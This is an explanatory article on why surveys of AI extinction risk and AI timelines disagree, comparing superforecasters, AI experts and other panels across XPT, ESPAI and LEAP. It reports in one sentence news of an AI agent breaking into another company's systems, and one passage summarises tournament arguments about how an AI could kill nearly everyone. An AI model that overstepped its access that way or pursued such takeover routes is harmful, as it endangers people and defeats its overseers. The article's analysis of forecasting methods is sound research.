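# How estimates of AI risk and AI timelines depend on who is asked

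## The published figures and what can make them differ

Most forecasts about advanced AI give either a probability that the technology will kill or permanently disempower humanity, often called "p(doom)", or a date by which machines will be able to do the work that people do. There are no past cases from which to calculate either, so researchers have surveyed people thought to have relevant knowledge since at least 2009. Individual estimates of p(doom) cover nearly the whole scale. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun, one of the best-known researchers in machine learning, believes it is effectively zero.

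Studies usually report a group's median, or middle answer, and medians lie closer together than that, though still far apart. Three of them often appear side by side: 0.38% from superforecasters (generalists with top records of accuracy on short-range questions), 5% from machine learning researchers, and 25% from AI safety specialists (people who work on preventing severe harm from advanced AI, whether in technical research, governance or strategy). The three groups answered different questions, which is easy to miss when the figures appear together.

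The superforecasters' figure comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. According to Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, participants estimated the chance that AI would "cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000" by 2100.

The 5% comes from the 2023 round of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), a repeated survey by the research group AI Impacts. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, told respondents to assume that machines able to outdo people at every task will exist at some point. Respondents then divided 100% among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", and the median share for the worst was 5%. The question set no deadline and gave extinction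 only as an example of an extremely bad outcome. Press coverage left out most of these details. Scientific American noted in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that headlines were variations on the claim that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity.

The 25% is the median answer from 59 people who attended the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small event for leaders in work on existential risk. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (2026) gives the question as "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" The question doesn't mention AI. Most attendees presumably had AI in mind, but one commented that most of their probability came from effects further downstream, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation.

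The XPT question covers a narrower outcome than the other two, so a person with consistent beliefs would almost certainly give it a lower probability. Some of the gap between 0.38% and the other two figures would therefore exist even if the respondents all agreed. How much is harder to say, because the respondents also differed in who they were, how the organisers recruited them and when they answered.

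### Four sources of difference

Economists, computer scientists and biosecurity specialists know different things and argue in different ways, which probably affects their forecasts, but views also differ within a discipline. In the survey of AI experts behind *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophic risk. Grace and colleagues likewise found that researchers who had thought more about AI risk gave extremely bad outcomes a higher probability. Both results fit equally well with the view that studying the arguments makes people worry and the view that worried people are more likely to study the arguments.

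The recruitment source is the list, network or event from which a study draws its panel, the people whose estimates it collects. A conference's author list and a funder's referrals can both supply "AI experts", but the two groups may have little in common. A selection effect occurs when the way respondents were recruited changes the result. The summit survey is a clear example. In the comments beneath it, one critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with a particular cluster of ideas. An organiser accepted that the group was selected in this way, as it would be for an event focused on existential risk, but disputed how much the event's reading material had swayed the answers.

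Even when a survey's contact list is flawless, nonresponse can bias the results if the people who ignore the invitation differ from those who answer. In 2023 only 15% of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted took their survey, and 38% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. If researchers with that level of worry were twice as likely to reply as their colleagues, the share among everyone contacted would be about 23%. If they were three times as likely, it would be about 17%. In the discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a forum post on the results, one contributor thought a threefold effect implausibly large, because the invitation described the survey as being about progress in AI and gave worried people no special reason to take part.

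Profession and recruitment source are usually confounded, meaning that they vary together and nobody can tell which produced a result. Suppose a team wants to compare AI experts with economists. It asks a charity that funds work on AI catastrophe to suggest the AI experts, and takes the economists from a professional association's membership list. The AI experts' median is 10% and the economists' is 1%. This doesn't show that knowledge of AI makes people worry, because all the AI experts belong to the charity's network and none of the economists do. Recruiting a thousand more people in the same way wouldn't separate the two explanations. The team also needs AI experts from a conference author list and economists suggested by the charity. If those AI experts gave 1% and those economists 10%, the network would account for the entire gap, whereas profession would if the figures were reversed.

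Superforecasters are selected for their forecasting record, not for their knowledge of a subject. The term goes back to Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner, and people earn it by assigning probabilities to many questions that events will soon settle and scoring near the top. Things that good forecasters call 70% likely happen about seven times in ten. The exact bar varies from study to study, as *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) points out. For the XPT, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), superforecasters had to have done well in short-term forecasting tournaments, while the domain experts, chosen for knowledge of the subject, typically worked on the relevant issues in academic departments, research labs or think tanks. In *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the Forecasting Research Institute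 described the two groups as having "distinctive claims to knowledge". The superforecasters' record rests mainly on short-range geopolitical and economic questions, and Hadshar notes limited evidence that it carries over to technical fields such as AI, to distant dates or to events unlike any before. There is also no ordinary way to check whether a person's one-in-a-million forecasts come true one time in a million.

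Estimates depend on the outcome, time limit and conditions specified in the question. The definitions below show how much the outcome can vary. The XPT superforecasters' median for AI extinction was 0.03% by 2050, less than a tenth of their figure for 2100. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) presents a round of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in which the median expert put the chance of the same AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and at 10% if it is rapid.

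The format of the answer can matter more than any of this, at least for people who are not used to small probabilities. Grace and colleagues describe an experiment from the XPT project in which college graduates gave estimates of existential risk nearly six orders of magnitude apart (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten) depending on how the organisers asked. The low estimates came from people who had first seen example odds of very unlikely events. Format also affects dates. In the 2023 ESPAI, some respondents named the year by which human-level AI would have a 50% chance of existing, and their answers implied a wait of 17 years, compared with 34 years for respondents who gave the chance for fixed years.

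The question format can change what a number refers to. One LEAP question asked experts to predict what share of the panel would, in 2030, pick a "rapid" scenario as the closest description of the state of AI. The average prediction was 23%. According to the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute first reported this as the probability of rapid progress and corrected it after a critic objected. The two can differ, because someone who is certain that most panellists will choose another scenario can still expect a quarter of the panel to choose "rapid".

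The last source of difference is the date when people answered, which can be years before publication. XPT forecasters stopped updating on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. The latest ESPAI round appeared in September 2026, but Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, dates the fieldwork to December 2024. Even months can matter. An organiser quoted in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the survey opened on 30 April 2026, just after Anthropic's Claude Mythos model appeared, and closed just before news that an OpenAI agent had broken into another company's systems.

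Two surveys can differ at once in their respondents' profession, how those respondents came to be in the sample, the question and the year. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed people who came to a Harvard event in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and asked them about extinction or severe disempowerment resulting from "unimpeded" AI development. It differs in all four ways from the ESPAI, which surveyed conference authors, so a gap between the two medians, whatever its size, would be very weak evidence about the effect of any one of them.

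### Outcomes and dates

In the XPT, extinction includes a world with fewer than 5,000 survivors. In both the XPT and LEAP, catastrophe means the death of more than 10% of humanity, roughly 800 million people today, within five years. A study by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, reported in NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, set a far lower threshold for "catastrophic harm", at more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses within five years. An expert could call harm on that scale likely and a LEAP-style catastrophe very unlikely without contradiction.

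Permanent disempowerment means that humanity survives but loses control of its future for good, and respondents interpret the details for themselves. One attendee at the summit would not count a future without humans as they are today, so long as considered human preferences still had a major influence on events. Another put extinction alone below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, and added that this might not make the future bad. ESPAI's organisers narrowed the term in some of their questions, asking about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The "extremely bad" category, the source of the 5%, is broader than any of these, though respondents gave it probabilities close to those they gave extinction and disempowerment. Grace and colleagues suggest that most respondents may have had similarly severe outcomes in mind.

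Timeline questions have the same difficulty. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is ESPAI's term for the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour (FAOL) is the point at which every occupation could be fully automated. Both concern feasibility, not adoption, and both leave out work for which being human is an intrinsic advantage, such as jury service. Since occupations consist of tasks, it seems that FAOL should arrive with HLMI or soon after. Yet in 2023 the aggregate forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 and FAOL a 50% chance by 2116, and the survey's organisers say they do not know why the dates are so far apart.

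Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no settled definition, so an AGI date is nearly useless for comparison without the definition used. In the summit survey, AGI meant AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, and several respondents said they gave later dates because this included manual jobs. In a follow-up questionnaire to the XPT, it meant cheap AI systems that can fully substitute for human labour, or a comparably deep transformation.

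### Medians, means and log odds

Answers about extinction are heavily skewed, with many people saying 1% or less and a few saying 50% or more. If five respondents answer 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 60%, their median is 5% and their mean is about 15%. If the most worried of them moves from 60% to 90%, the mean rises to about 21% and the median stays at 5%. This skew is why the mean was higher than the median in both ESPAI (9% against 5%) and the summit's figures (34% against 25%). Comparing one study's mean with another's median therefore exaggerates or hides the gap between them.

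Medians also have a weakness. Because people answer in round numbers, a small shift in opinion can move a median from one round number to the next. In 2023, 47% of those who answered ESPAI's general question about extinction or disempowerment gave a probability of at least 10%, and the median was 5%. On a variant about humans losing control of AI, 51% did, which put the median at 10%.

Percentages also make small risks hard to compare. The step from 0.38% to 5% looks smaller than the step from 5% to 25%, but it multiplies the risk by 13, while the second multiplies it by five. Log odds show these steps more evenly. The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p*/(1−*p*), and the log odds are the logarithm of the odds, here to base ten, so each whole unit is a factor of ten in the odds. A probability of 3% gives odds of 0.03/0.97, or 0.031, and log odds of −1.51. The three opening figures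 have log odds of −2.42, −1.28 and −0.48. The highest is a little under two units above the lowest, a factor of about 87 in the odds. An answer of exactly zero can't be placed on this scale, which is inconvenient because, according to a comment on the summit survey, seven XPT participants gave that answer.

### What each kind of study can isolate

When researchers give several groups the same questionnaire at the same time, as in the XPT and LEAP, differences in wording or date cannot explain a gap between the groups' answers. The gap must come from who the respondents are. It may reflect their disciplines or how they were recruited, and the questionnaire alone is not enough to tell which.

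A survey of one group cannot compare professions, but it can measure the other influences rather well. ESPAI's organisers gave different wordings to random subsets of respondents, so a difference between the subsets reflects the wording and little else. They also repeat the survey, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Comparing rounds shows the effect of the date if the list of invited researchers stays similar. The list changed somewhat between 2022 and 2023, from two conferences to six publication venues. However, authors from the original two held much the same views as the full 2023 sample.

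The XPT used structured debate to bring together people who disagreed. Superforecasters and domain experts first forecast alone, then discussed the questions within their own group, then met in mixed teams and forecast again. If a gap exists because one side lacks facts that the other has, discussion should shrink it. A gap that survives suggests another cause, such as different starting assumptions about how fast technology changes the world, or participants not listening to each other.

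None of these designs shows whose estimates are right. That would require scoring forecasts against events, which Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) explain in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* is difficult because feedback on accuracy is slow and good proxies for long-run outcomes are elusive. Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 for decades, and if humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to score the forecasts. Researchers can, however, score the same people's forecasts about nearer events, such as benchmark results or AI spending. A group that does better on those deserves some extra trust on the long-range question, but how much depends on whether skill at short-range forecasting carries over to long-range forecasting.

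## A tournament that asked several groups the same questions

In the XPT, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Both groups answered the same questions during the same five months, so the gap must come from who the participants were. That depends a good deal on how the organisers found them.

### Recruitment and screening

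According to the institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the superforecasters had earned their track record in tournaments held by the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting programme that Tetlock helped to found.

Nobody keeps an equivalent list of experts on human extinction, and the organisers found theirs at least partly by advertising. *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, a call posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in spring 2022, invited people who had studied existential risk "formally or informally" and encouraged anyone unsure of qualifying to apply anyway. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out where time and money do the most good, and many of its members consider an AI catastrophe one of the world's most pressing problems. The call carried endorsements from William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders,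 and Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. Participants had to commit at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks and would be paid between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on their engagement and accuracy. A nuclear strategist who considered human extinction a fringe subject would have had little reason to apply.

More than 500 people expressed interest. Two analysts independently classified applicants by their publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements after a group discussion. These details come from the journal version of the study as quoted in *Deep Analysis*, an unverified AI-generated comparison of the 2023 working paper with the 2025 article. Screening can remove unqualified applicants, but it can't add experts who never applied. The organisers acknowledged in an appendix that the people who signed up were not a representative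 sample of experts in each field.

Published descriptions disagree about how many people took part. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* gives 170 participants, half of them superforecasters. Hadshar gives 169, made up of 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, yet her tables contain AI forecasts from 88 superforecasters. Most likely, someone swapped the two numbers and the tournament had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The dropout figures support this. Commenters on the working paper quote dropout rates of 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts, and the journal article, as quoted in *Deep Analysis*, says that 72 superforecasters and 39 experts finished. Those figures match if 89 superforecasters and 80 experts started, whereas Hadshar's numbers would give dropout rates of 10% and 56%.

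### Stages and incentives

According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the plan was to combine experts' knowledge with superforecasters' skill at prediction to produce good forecasts. Participants answered 59 questions, many with several deadlines, and typically spent dozens of hours on them. They forecast alone first, then worked in teams online. From an early point they could see one another's forecasts and reasoning, and after the opening stage they were not necessarily anonymous. Each team also wrote up the main arguments for and against its members' forecasts. The plan did not work as intended. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially swayed the other.

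The main tournament didn't include questions about engineered pathogens, because some funders worried that discussing the subject could spread dangerous information. The organisers asked those questions in a single survey afterwards, without any debate.

Paying people for accuracy is easy when the answer will be known within a year or two. For questions with deadlines after 2030, the organisers used reciprocal scoring instead. Each participant gave a forecast and predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and those who predicted the two groups best scored highest. A person who privately believed that AI had a 30% chance of causing extinction could score well by correctly guessing that most superforecasters would say less than 1%. The organisers also gave prizes for good written rationales.

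Reciprocal scoring rests on the idea that people who understand what others think may also judge the world well. Hadshar cites evidence that reciprocal scores correlate with accuracy on short-range questions, though nobody knows whether the link holds over decades. If it does, the lower AI estimates deserve more weight, because the people with the best reciprocal scores gave low ones. The 16 superforecasters in the top fifth for reciprocal scoring gave a median of 0.088% for human extinction from AI by 2100. The five AI experts in the top fifth gave a median of 0.24%, which is below the figure for all superforecasters.

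Five people is a very small sample, however. Superforecasters did better at reciprocal scoring only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. They were no better than the experts at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small social circle who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other, so their higher scores may come from knowing each other's opinions rather than from being better at predicting the future.

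### What the groups said about AI

The AI figures below are medians from 88 superforecasters and from 29 or 30 AI experts, depending on the question. The last column is the experts' figure divided by the superforecasters'.

| Outcome | By | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| Extinction | 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |
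| Catastrophe | 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 |
| Catastrophe | 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 7 |
| Catastrophe | 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 6 |

The ratio between the two groups' extinction estimates shrinks from 200 to 8 as the deadline moves from 2030 to 2100, while the gap widens from 0.02 to 2.6 percentage points. The ratio better reflects how the two groups were thinking.

A disagreement about timing would produce this pattern. If both groups think advanced AI is dangerous but one expects it decades later than the other, only the group that expects it earlier will see much risk by 2030. By 2100, most of the later group's expected arrival dates will have passed too, so its risk estimates will be closer to the other group's. There is some direct evidence that the groups differed on timing. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters gave a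 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, while domain experts gave 9%.

Part of the shrinkage may also be an artefact of very small numbers. The superforecasters' median for 2030 is one in a million. If it had been one in 100,000, the ratio would have been 20 instead of 200, and probably nobody can reliably tell those two probabilities apart. The figures for 2100 are a safer guide to how far apart the groups were.

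In a survey after the tournament, the organisers tried to separate timing from danger by asking participants to assume that labour-replacing AGI had arisen by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 was 1% with this assumption, compared with 0.225% for AI extinction without it. The AI experts' median was 6%, compared with 2%. The experts' median was about nine times the superforecasters' without the assumption and six times with it. In log odds, the assumption closes only about a sixth of the gap. On this evidence, most of the disagreement is about how dangerous AGI would be once it exists.

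The two estimates aren't directly comparable, though, because the tournament asked about extinction caused by AI, while the follow-up asked for the probability of "human extinction" in a world where AGI had arrived, which would include other causes. In the tournament, the median superforecaster put extinction from all causes by 2100 at 1%, with no assumption about AGI, so the apparent quadrupling of the superforecasters' estimate could come entirely from the broader question. Participants may still have understood the follow-up to be about AI. When the deadline moved from 2100 to 2200, still assuming AGI by 2070, the medians were 3% and 7%, a ratio of only a little over two.

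The superforecasters' timelines for advanced AI depended heavily on the definition. The median superforecaster gave a 50% chance that "advanced AI", as the tournament defined it, would exist by 2060. In the follow-up survey, the same group gave a 13% chance of AGI, in the labour-substituting sense, by 2070. They gave a 3.75% chance of transformative AI, which the organisers defined as a year in which world output is more than 15% above its previous peak. These forecasts can therefore be cited as evidence that superforecasters are sceptical about timelines or that they are not.

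Extinction would also be harder to bring about than catastrophe. Teams that gave low figures argued that killing all but 5,000 people would be an enormous logistical task, because millions live in remote places and an AI system would have little reason to make the effort to reach them. They also expected people to defend themselves. Teams that gave higher figures pointed to the number of possible methods, including bioweapons, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains, and argued that an AI system that improved itself might find others that nobody has thought of.

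The medians suggest that the two groups disagreed mainly about whether an AI catastrophe would happen, and only a little about how likely one would be to kill everyone. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 is about 18% of their median for catastrophe, and the AI experts' is 25% of theirs. These percentages are ratios of medians, not any single participant's view.

The superforecasters thought AI was five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction by 2100, and far more likely than engineered pathogens. Their median estimates were 0.074% for nuclear war and 0.01% for engineered pathogens. When participants divided an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 extra researchers, among the risks, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share. But the superforecasters thought nuclear war was more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe, at 4% against 2.13%.

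### Experts from other fields

AI experts and superforecasters differ both in what they know and in how they were recruited. The tournament's specialists in nuclear, biological, climate and general existential risk make a better comparison group, because they applied through the same process as the AI experts but most of them had no special knowledge of AI. If they were as worried about AI as the AI experts were, recruitment would be a likelier explanation than knowledge of AI for the gap between the AI experts and the superforecasters.

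Hadshar's account of the AI results compares only AI experts with superforecasters, and the widely quoted 3% and 0.38% come from that comparison. Other results from the tournament are also relevant to how estimates depend on who is asked.

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median domain expert put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, against 1% for the median superforecaster. Only about 30 of the 80 experts specialized in AI. If the median covers all 80, at least 40 answered 6% or more, so at least ten or so of those were specialists in other subjects. That would mean high estimates of extinction risk weren't confined to AI experts, though the calculation doesn't show what the other specialists were worried about.

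The institute also found that participants who gave high figures for AI risk strongly tended to give high figures for biological and nuclear risks too. A general tendency to find disasters plausible would explain this, and so would belonging to a community that discusses these risks together. Specialist knowledge doesn't easily explain it, since knowing how neural networks work shouldn't make a person more worried about nuclear weapons.

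Measured as a ratio, the gap between specialists and superforecasters was about as large for extinction from nuclear war as for extinction from AI. Domain experts put the chance of nuclear extinction by 2100 at 0.55%, according to figures from the working paper that a commenter quotes beneath the institute's announcement. That is 7.4 times the superforecasters' 0.074%. For AI extinction, the ratio is 7.9. The institute's own summary describes the two groups as furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, but it measures the gap in percentage points.

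This makes explanations that apply only to AI less convincing. If AI experts gave high figures because they understood something about the technology that superforecasters had missed, nuclear experts would need separate knowledge that put their figures above the superforecasters' by almost exactly the same factor, even though nuclear weapons have existed since 1945 and superforecasters can easily read about them. That's possible, but a common cause is simpler. People may choose a career studying a danger because they already think it's serious. The organisers may have attracted the most worried members of each field. Superforecasters may also habitually give very low figures to events without precedent. All three would produce a similar gap in every field, so the nuclear result can't distinguish between them. It also can't show which side is right, because specialists in both fields could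 be right to be more alarmed.

### Effective altruism and the experts

The recruitment process had one measurable effect on the makeup of the groups. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters reported having attended an effective altruism meetup, according to a passage of the working paper that the same commenter quotes. That is roughly 34 of 80 experts and eight of 89 superforecasters.

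Neither the institute's announcement nor Hadshar's post gives medians by attendance, and the published percentages are compatible with the network explaining anywhere from none of the gap to most or all of it. If every expert who had attended a meetup gave a higher estimate than every expert who hadn't, the attendees would fill the top 42% of the ranking, and only about one in seven non-attendees would be above the overall median of 3%. The typical non-attendee could then have been far below 3%, perhaps as low as the typical superforecaster, and the network would account for most or all of the gap. If attendance had nothing to do with people's estimates, the median for non-attendees would be about 3%, and the network would explain none of the gap.

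The 42% also covers experts in every subject. The share may well have been higher among AI experts, because much of the movement's attention goes to AI. If it was above half, the median AI expert could have been an attendee, and the network could explain even more.

Attendance is a crude measure. It includes someone who went to one meetup out of curiosity, but may miss someone who lives far from any city and has read the movement's forum every day for years. It also doesn't show whether attending made people worry about AI, since some probably went because they were already worried.

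The movement's influence doesn't easily explain the nuclear figures either. *The Precipice* (2020), by the philosopher Toby Ord, one of the movement's founders, has probably the best-known set of estimates from inside it. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2120 at 0.1% from nuclear war and 10% from AI. If the nuclear experts had been repeating the movement's views, their estimate for extinction, a narrower outcome than existential catastrophe, should have been below 0.1%, but it was more than five times that. An existential risk network could have supplied experts who were worried in general, but they probably didn't get their numbers from it.

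A strong forecasting record doesn't by itself mean that a forecaster will give a low estimate of AI risk. Samotsvety, a small group of forecasters with an excellent competition record, had made an earlier estimate. A commenter on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* quotes the average of 13 members as a 25% chance of misaligned AI taking over by 2100, provided that no other catastrophe happened before such AI existed. The XPT's superforecasters gave 2.13% to a different outcome, the death of a tenth of humanity, but the difference in definitions seems unlikely to explain a twelvefold gap. Someone replying on the page suggested that the XPT had the larger sample and incentives for accuracy, and guessed that Samotsvety's members had thought about the subject for longer and had more technical knowledge.

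### Small groups and people who left

The median of 29 forecasts is the fifteenth in order. If the 29 AI experts were a random draw from a larger population of similar experts, that population's median would have roughly a 94% chance of lying between the tenth and twentieth forecasts, a range that could be wide because the forecasts were so spread out. The other 50 or so experts covered nuclear, biological, climate and general existential risk, with roughly a dozen for each.

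For extinction from any cause, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the median forecast was twice the lower end for superforecasters, three times for experts in particular fields, and five times for general existential risk experts. These intervals account for random sampling error but not for any bias in who applied, which could be larger.

Half of the experts didn't finish the tournament, compared with fewer than one in five superforecasters. One participant who had done less than they wanted recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast about a pandemic, and waiting so long for feedback that they had forgotten their own reasoning when it came. A commenter on the institute's announcement suggested that the experts who stayed may have been more open than their peers to unusual conclusions, such as human extinction within the century. The commenter reasoned that spending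 months on a forecasting tournament is normal for a superforecaster but unusual for an academic or a policy analyst, and that people who make unusual decisions may also be more open to unusual conclusions. Nobody has tested this, though the commenter pointed out that the organisers could have done so with a personality questionnaire.

The follow-up survey gives some idea of how much the medians depend on who remains. Among the 78 superforecasters who answered it, the median forecast for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.225%, compared with 0.38% for all 88. Among the 21 AI experts who answered it, the median was 2%, compared with 3% for all 29. These medians are lower by about two-fifths and a third. In both groups, the people who answered were the less worried ones, which is evidence against the theory that worried people are more persistent. The ratio between the two groups' medians rose only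 from about eight to nine, which is mildly reassuring about the gap but not about either median.

### The Unjournal evaluations

The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, published two reviews of the working paper in the summer of 2024, *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024) and *Evaluation 2 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024). *Deep Analysis* lists their main concerns, but it is an unverified AI-generated summary and should be treated with caution. The evaluators questioned whether the choice of experts was reasonable and whether the organisers had dealt adequately with bias from dropout. They thought the confidence intervals did not capture the uncertainty properly and the methods for combining forecasts were inappropriate. They also criticised the lack of training. The recruitment call, however, had promised a training module that improved accuracy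 in a randomised trial.

The evaluators also asked whether participants had anchored on earlier estimates, which the organisers displayed alongside the questions. According to one forum commenter, the background material for AI extinction listed seven previous forecasts and survey results, four of which were exactly 5%. If that list pulled answers towards 5%, it probably raised both superforecasters' and experts' figures, because both groups saw it. It could explain part of the gap only if the experts were more easily influenced. That is plausible, since superforecasters are good at working with probabilities, but an employee of the institute argued that most of the experts already had settled views on these topics and so were less likely to be swayed. The employee also thought the superforecasters would be harder to mislead than the public, whose answers had varied enormously with the format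 of the question.

The researchers didn't publish a reply to the evaluations. The 2025 journal article responds to some of the same points, though the journal's reviewers may have asked for those changes. It comes with data and code for replication, and it discusses the Delphi method, an older technique in which experts revise their forecasts anonymously over several rounds. The researchers concede that letting participants know who was speaking may have been a mistake, because people change their minds more easily when they haven't committed themselves in public. The article covers dropout in less detail than the working paper did. A footnote states that 111 people completed all the stages and that the relevant analyses include the forecasts of those who left.

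## Panels that compare computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers

The XPT's organisers advertised for experts to apply. When the same institute started LEAP in June 2025, it drew up lists of people policymakers would be likely to consult and invited them. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts who each completed at least one of the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people working in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 researchers at policy organisations. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public answered the same questions.

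Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom had already sent one questionnaire to four recruitment lists in 2012–13. But Murphy and colleagues point out that early surveys like theirs measured the range of opinion and didn't ask questions whose answers could later be checked. Most of LEAP's questions, such as what share of American electricity goes to AI, will have answers that can be looked up. The Forecasting Research Institute gives prizes for accuracy and plans to run the panel for three years.

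### Where the experts came from

The computer scientists on the list were the most-cited authors in AI within each age group and researchers with the top-rated papers at the main machine learning conferences. For economists, the organisers combined highly cited authors on AI and technology, members of the US Economic Experts Panel (a standing group of prominent economists) and people who had attended economics conferences about AI. They found industry staff through the credits on leading AI models and through companies that had raised a lot of money. For the policy group, they listed research staff at think tanks and similar institutions. They also invited people from TIME magazine's lists of influential people in AI, and 12 joined.

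These initial lists produced too few participants, so the organisers extended them.

| Profession | Initial list | Extended list | Took part | Share of extended list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 454 | 719 | 61 | 8% |
| Economics | 391 | 773 | 66 | 9% |
| Industry | 561 | 1,640 | 57 | 3% |
| Policy | 367 | 881 | 96 | 11% |

About 7% of the experts on the extended lists took part, compared with 60 of the 67 superforecasters the institute invited. Nonresponse could therefore have affected the experts' figures much more.

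The table accounts for 280 of the 339 experts. Referrals probably explain much of the difference, since invited experts could recommend colleagues and added 172 names this way. A referred person had to fit one of the four categories or have more than 1,000 academic citations (300 for doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers), but this filter removed only seven of those who enrolled. The organisers also sorted people by the job they held when they joined, so someone on the computer science list who had since moved to an AI company counts as industry in LEAP's results but as a computer scientist in the table above.

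The experts who replied had similar experience and academic prominence to those invited, but their affiliations differed. About 14% of the people on the initial lists had ties to effective altruism, compared with 28% of respondents. Staff of leading AI labs made up 18% of the lists and only 8% of respondents. The definition of a tie to effective altruism was deliberately broad, covering anyone who worked on AI safety or whose employer had received funding from the movement. Even so, the figures imply that people with such ties were more than twice as likely to join the panel as people without them. The XPT also overrepresented people with ties to the movement, but its organisers had recruited through the movement's own forum, whereas these lists came from citation counts and staff directories.

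To correct for this, Murphy and colleagues gave less weight to overrepresented groups and more to underrepresented ones until the sample resembled the initial lists. After weighting, people with ties to effective altruism made up 12% of the panel, and the overall results barely changed. This is fairly good evidence that the movement's members didn't determine the medians. If all of them had given higher forecasts than everyone else, the panel's median would have been at about the 69th percentile of the other respondents' forecasts before weighting and the 57th after. Forecasts varied so much that a shift of that size would have been noticeable on many questions.

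Weighting can't fix everything, though, because it assumes that the lab employees who answered think like those who didn't. These results also don't show whether the movement's members give higher estimates of extinction risk, because the early surveys covered capabilities, adoption and economic or social effects.

### Differences between the professions

Murphy and colleagues did not find that economists were more sceptical about AI progress or that employees of AI companies were more bullish, although both groups have those reputations. They compared answers to 14 questions where it was clear whether a higher or lower answer meant faster progress. Most of the questions covered several dates, and many asked for a low, middle and high estimate, so they produced 68 separate forecasts. Comparing the four professions in pairs gave six comparisons per forecast, or 408 in total.

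The researchers used the Mann–Whitney U test for each comparison. It ranks both groups' answers together and checks whether one group's answers tend to rank higher than they would if group membership made no difference. The test doesn't assume that answers follow a bell curve, which is useful for forecasts with a few extreme values. Only 32 of the 408 comparisons, or 7.8%, were statistically significant at the 5% level. About 20 would be expected to be significant by chance if the professions had identical views.

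The excess of 32 over 20 is hard to interpret because the comparisons aren't independent. Someone who expects many driverless cars in 2027 will almost certainly expect many in 2030, so a single chance difference between two groups can produce several significant results.

The experts disagreed a great deal. Asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, a quarter of them said 81% or more and a quarter said 30% or less. (These are seven famous problems in mathematics, only one of which had been solved when the panel answered.) The median forecast was that generative AI would assist 18% of American work hours in 2030, with a quarter of experts at 9% or below and a quarter at 30% or above. Murphy and colleagues attributed about half of the total variation in experts' forecasts to people's uncertainty about their own answers and about half to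 disagreement between people. Whether a panellist is an economist is a very poor predictor of which side of the disagreement they will be on.

Superforecasters were closer to the experts than one might expect from the XPT. The two groups' forecasts were statistically indistinguishable in 69% of cases, while superforecasters expected less progress than the experts in 26% and more in 4%. The table shows three questions on which the groups differed. The figures in the last row are averages and the others are medians.

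| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars' share of US ride-hailing trips in 2030 | 20% | 8% | 12% |
| Share of sales of newly approved US drugs that comes from AI-discovered drugs in 2040 | 25% | 45% | 15% |
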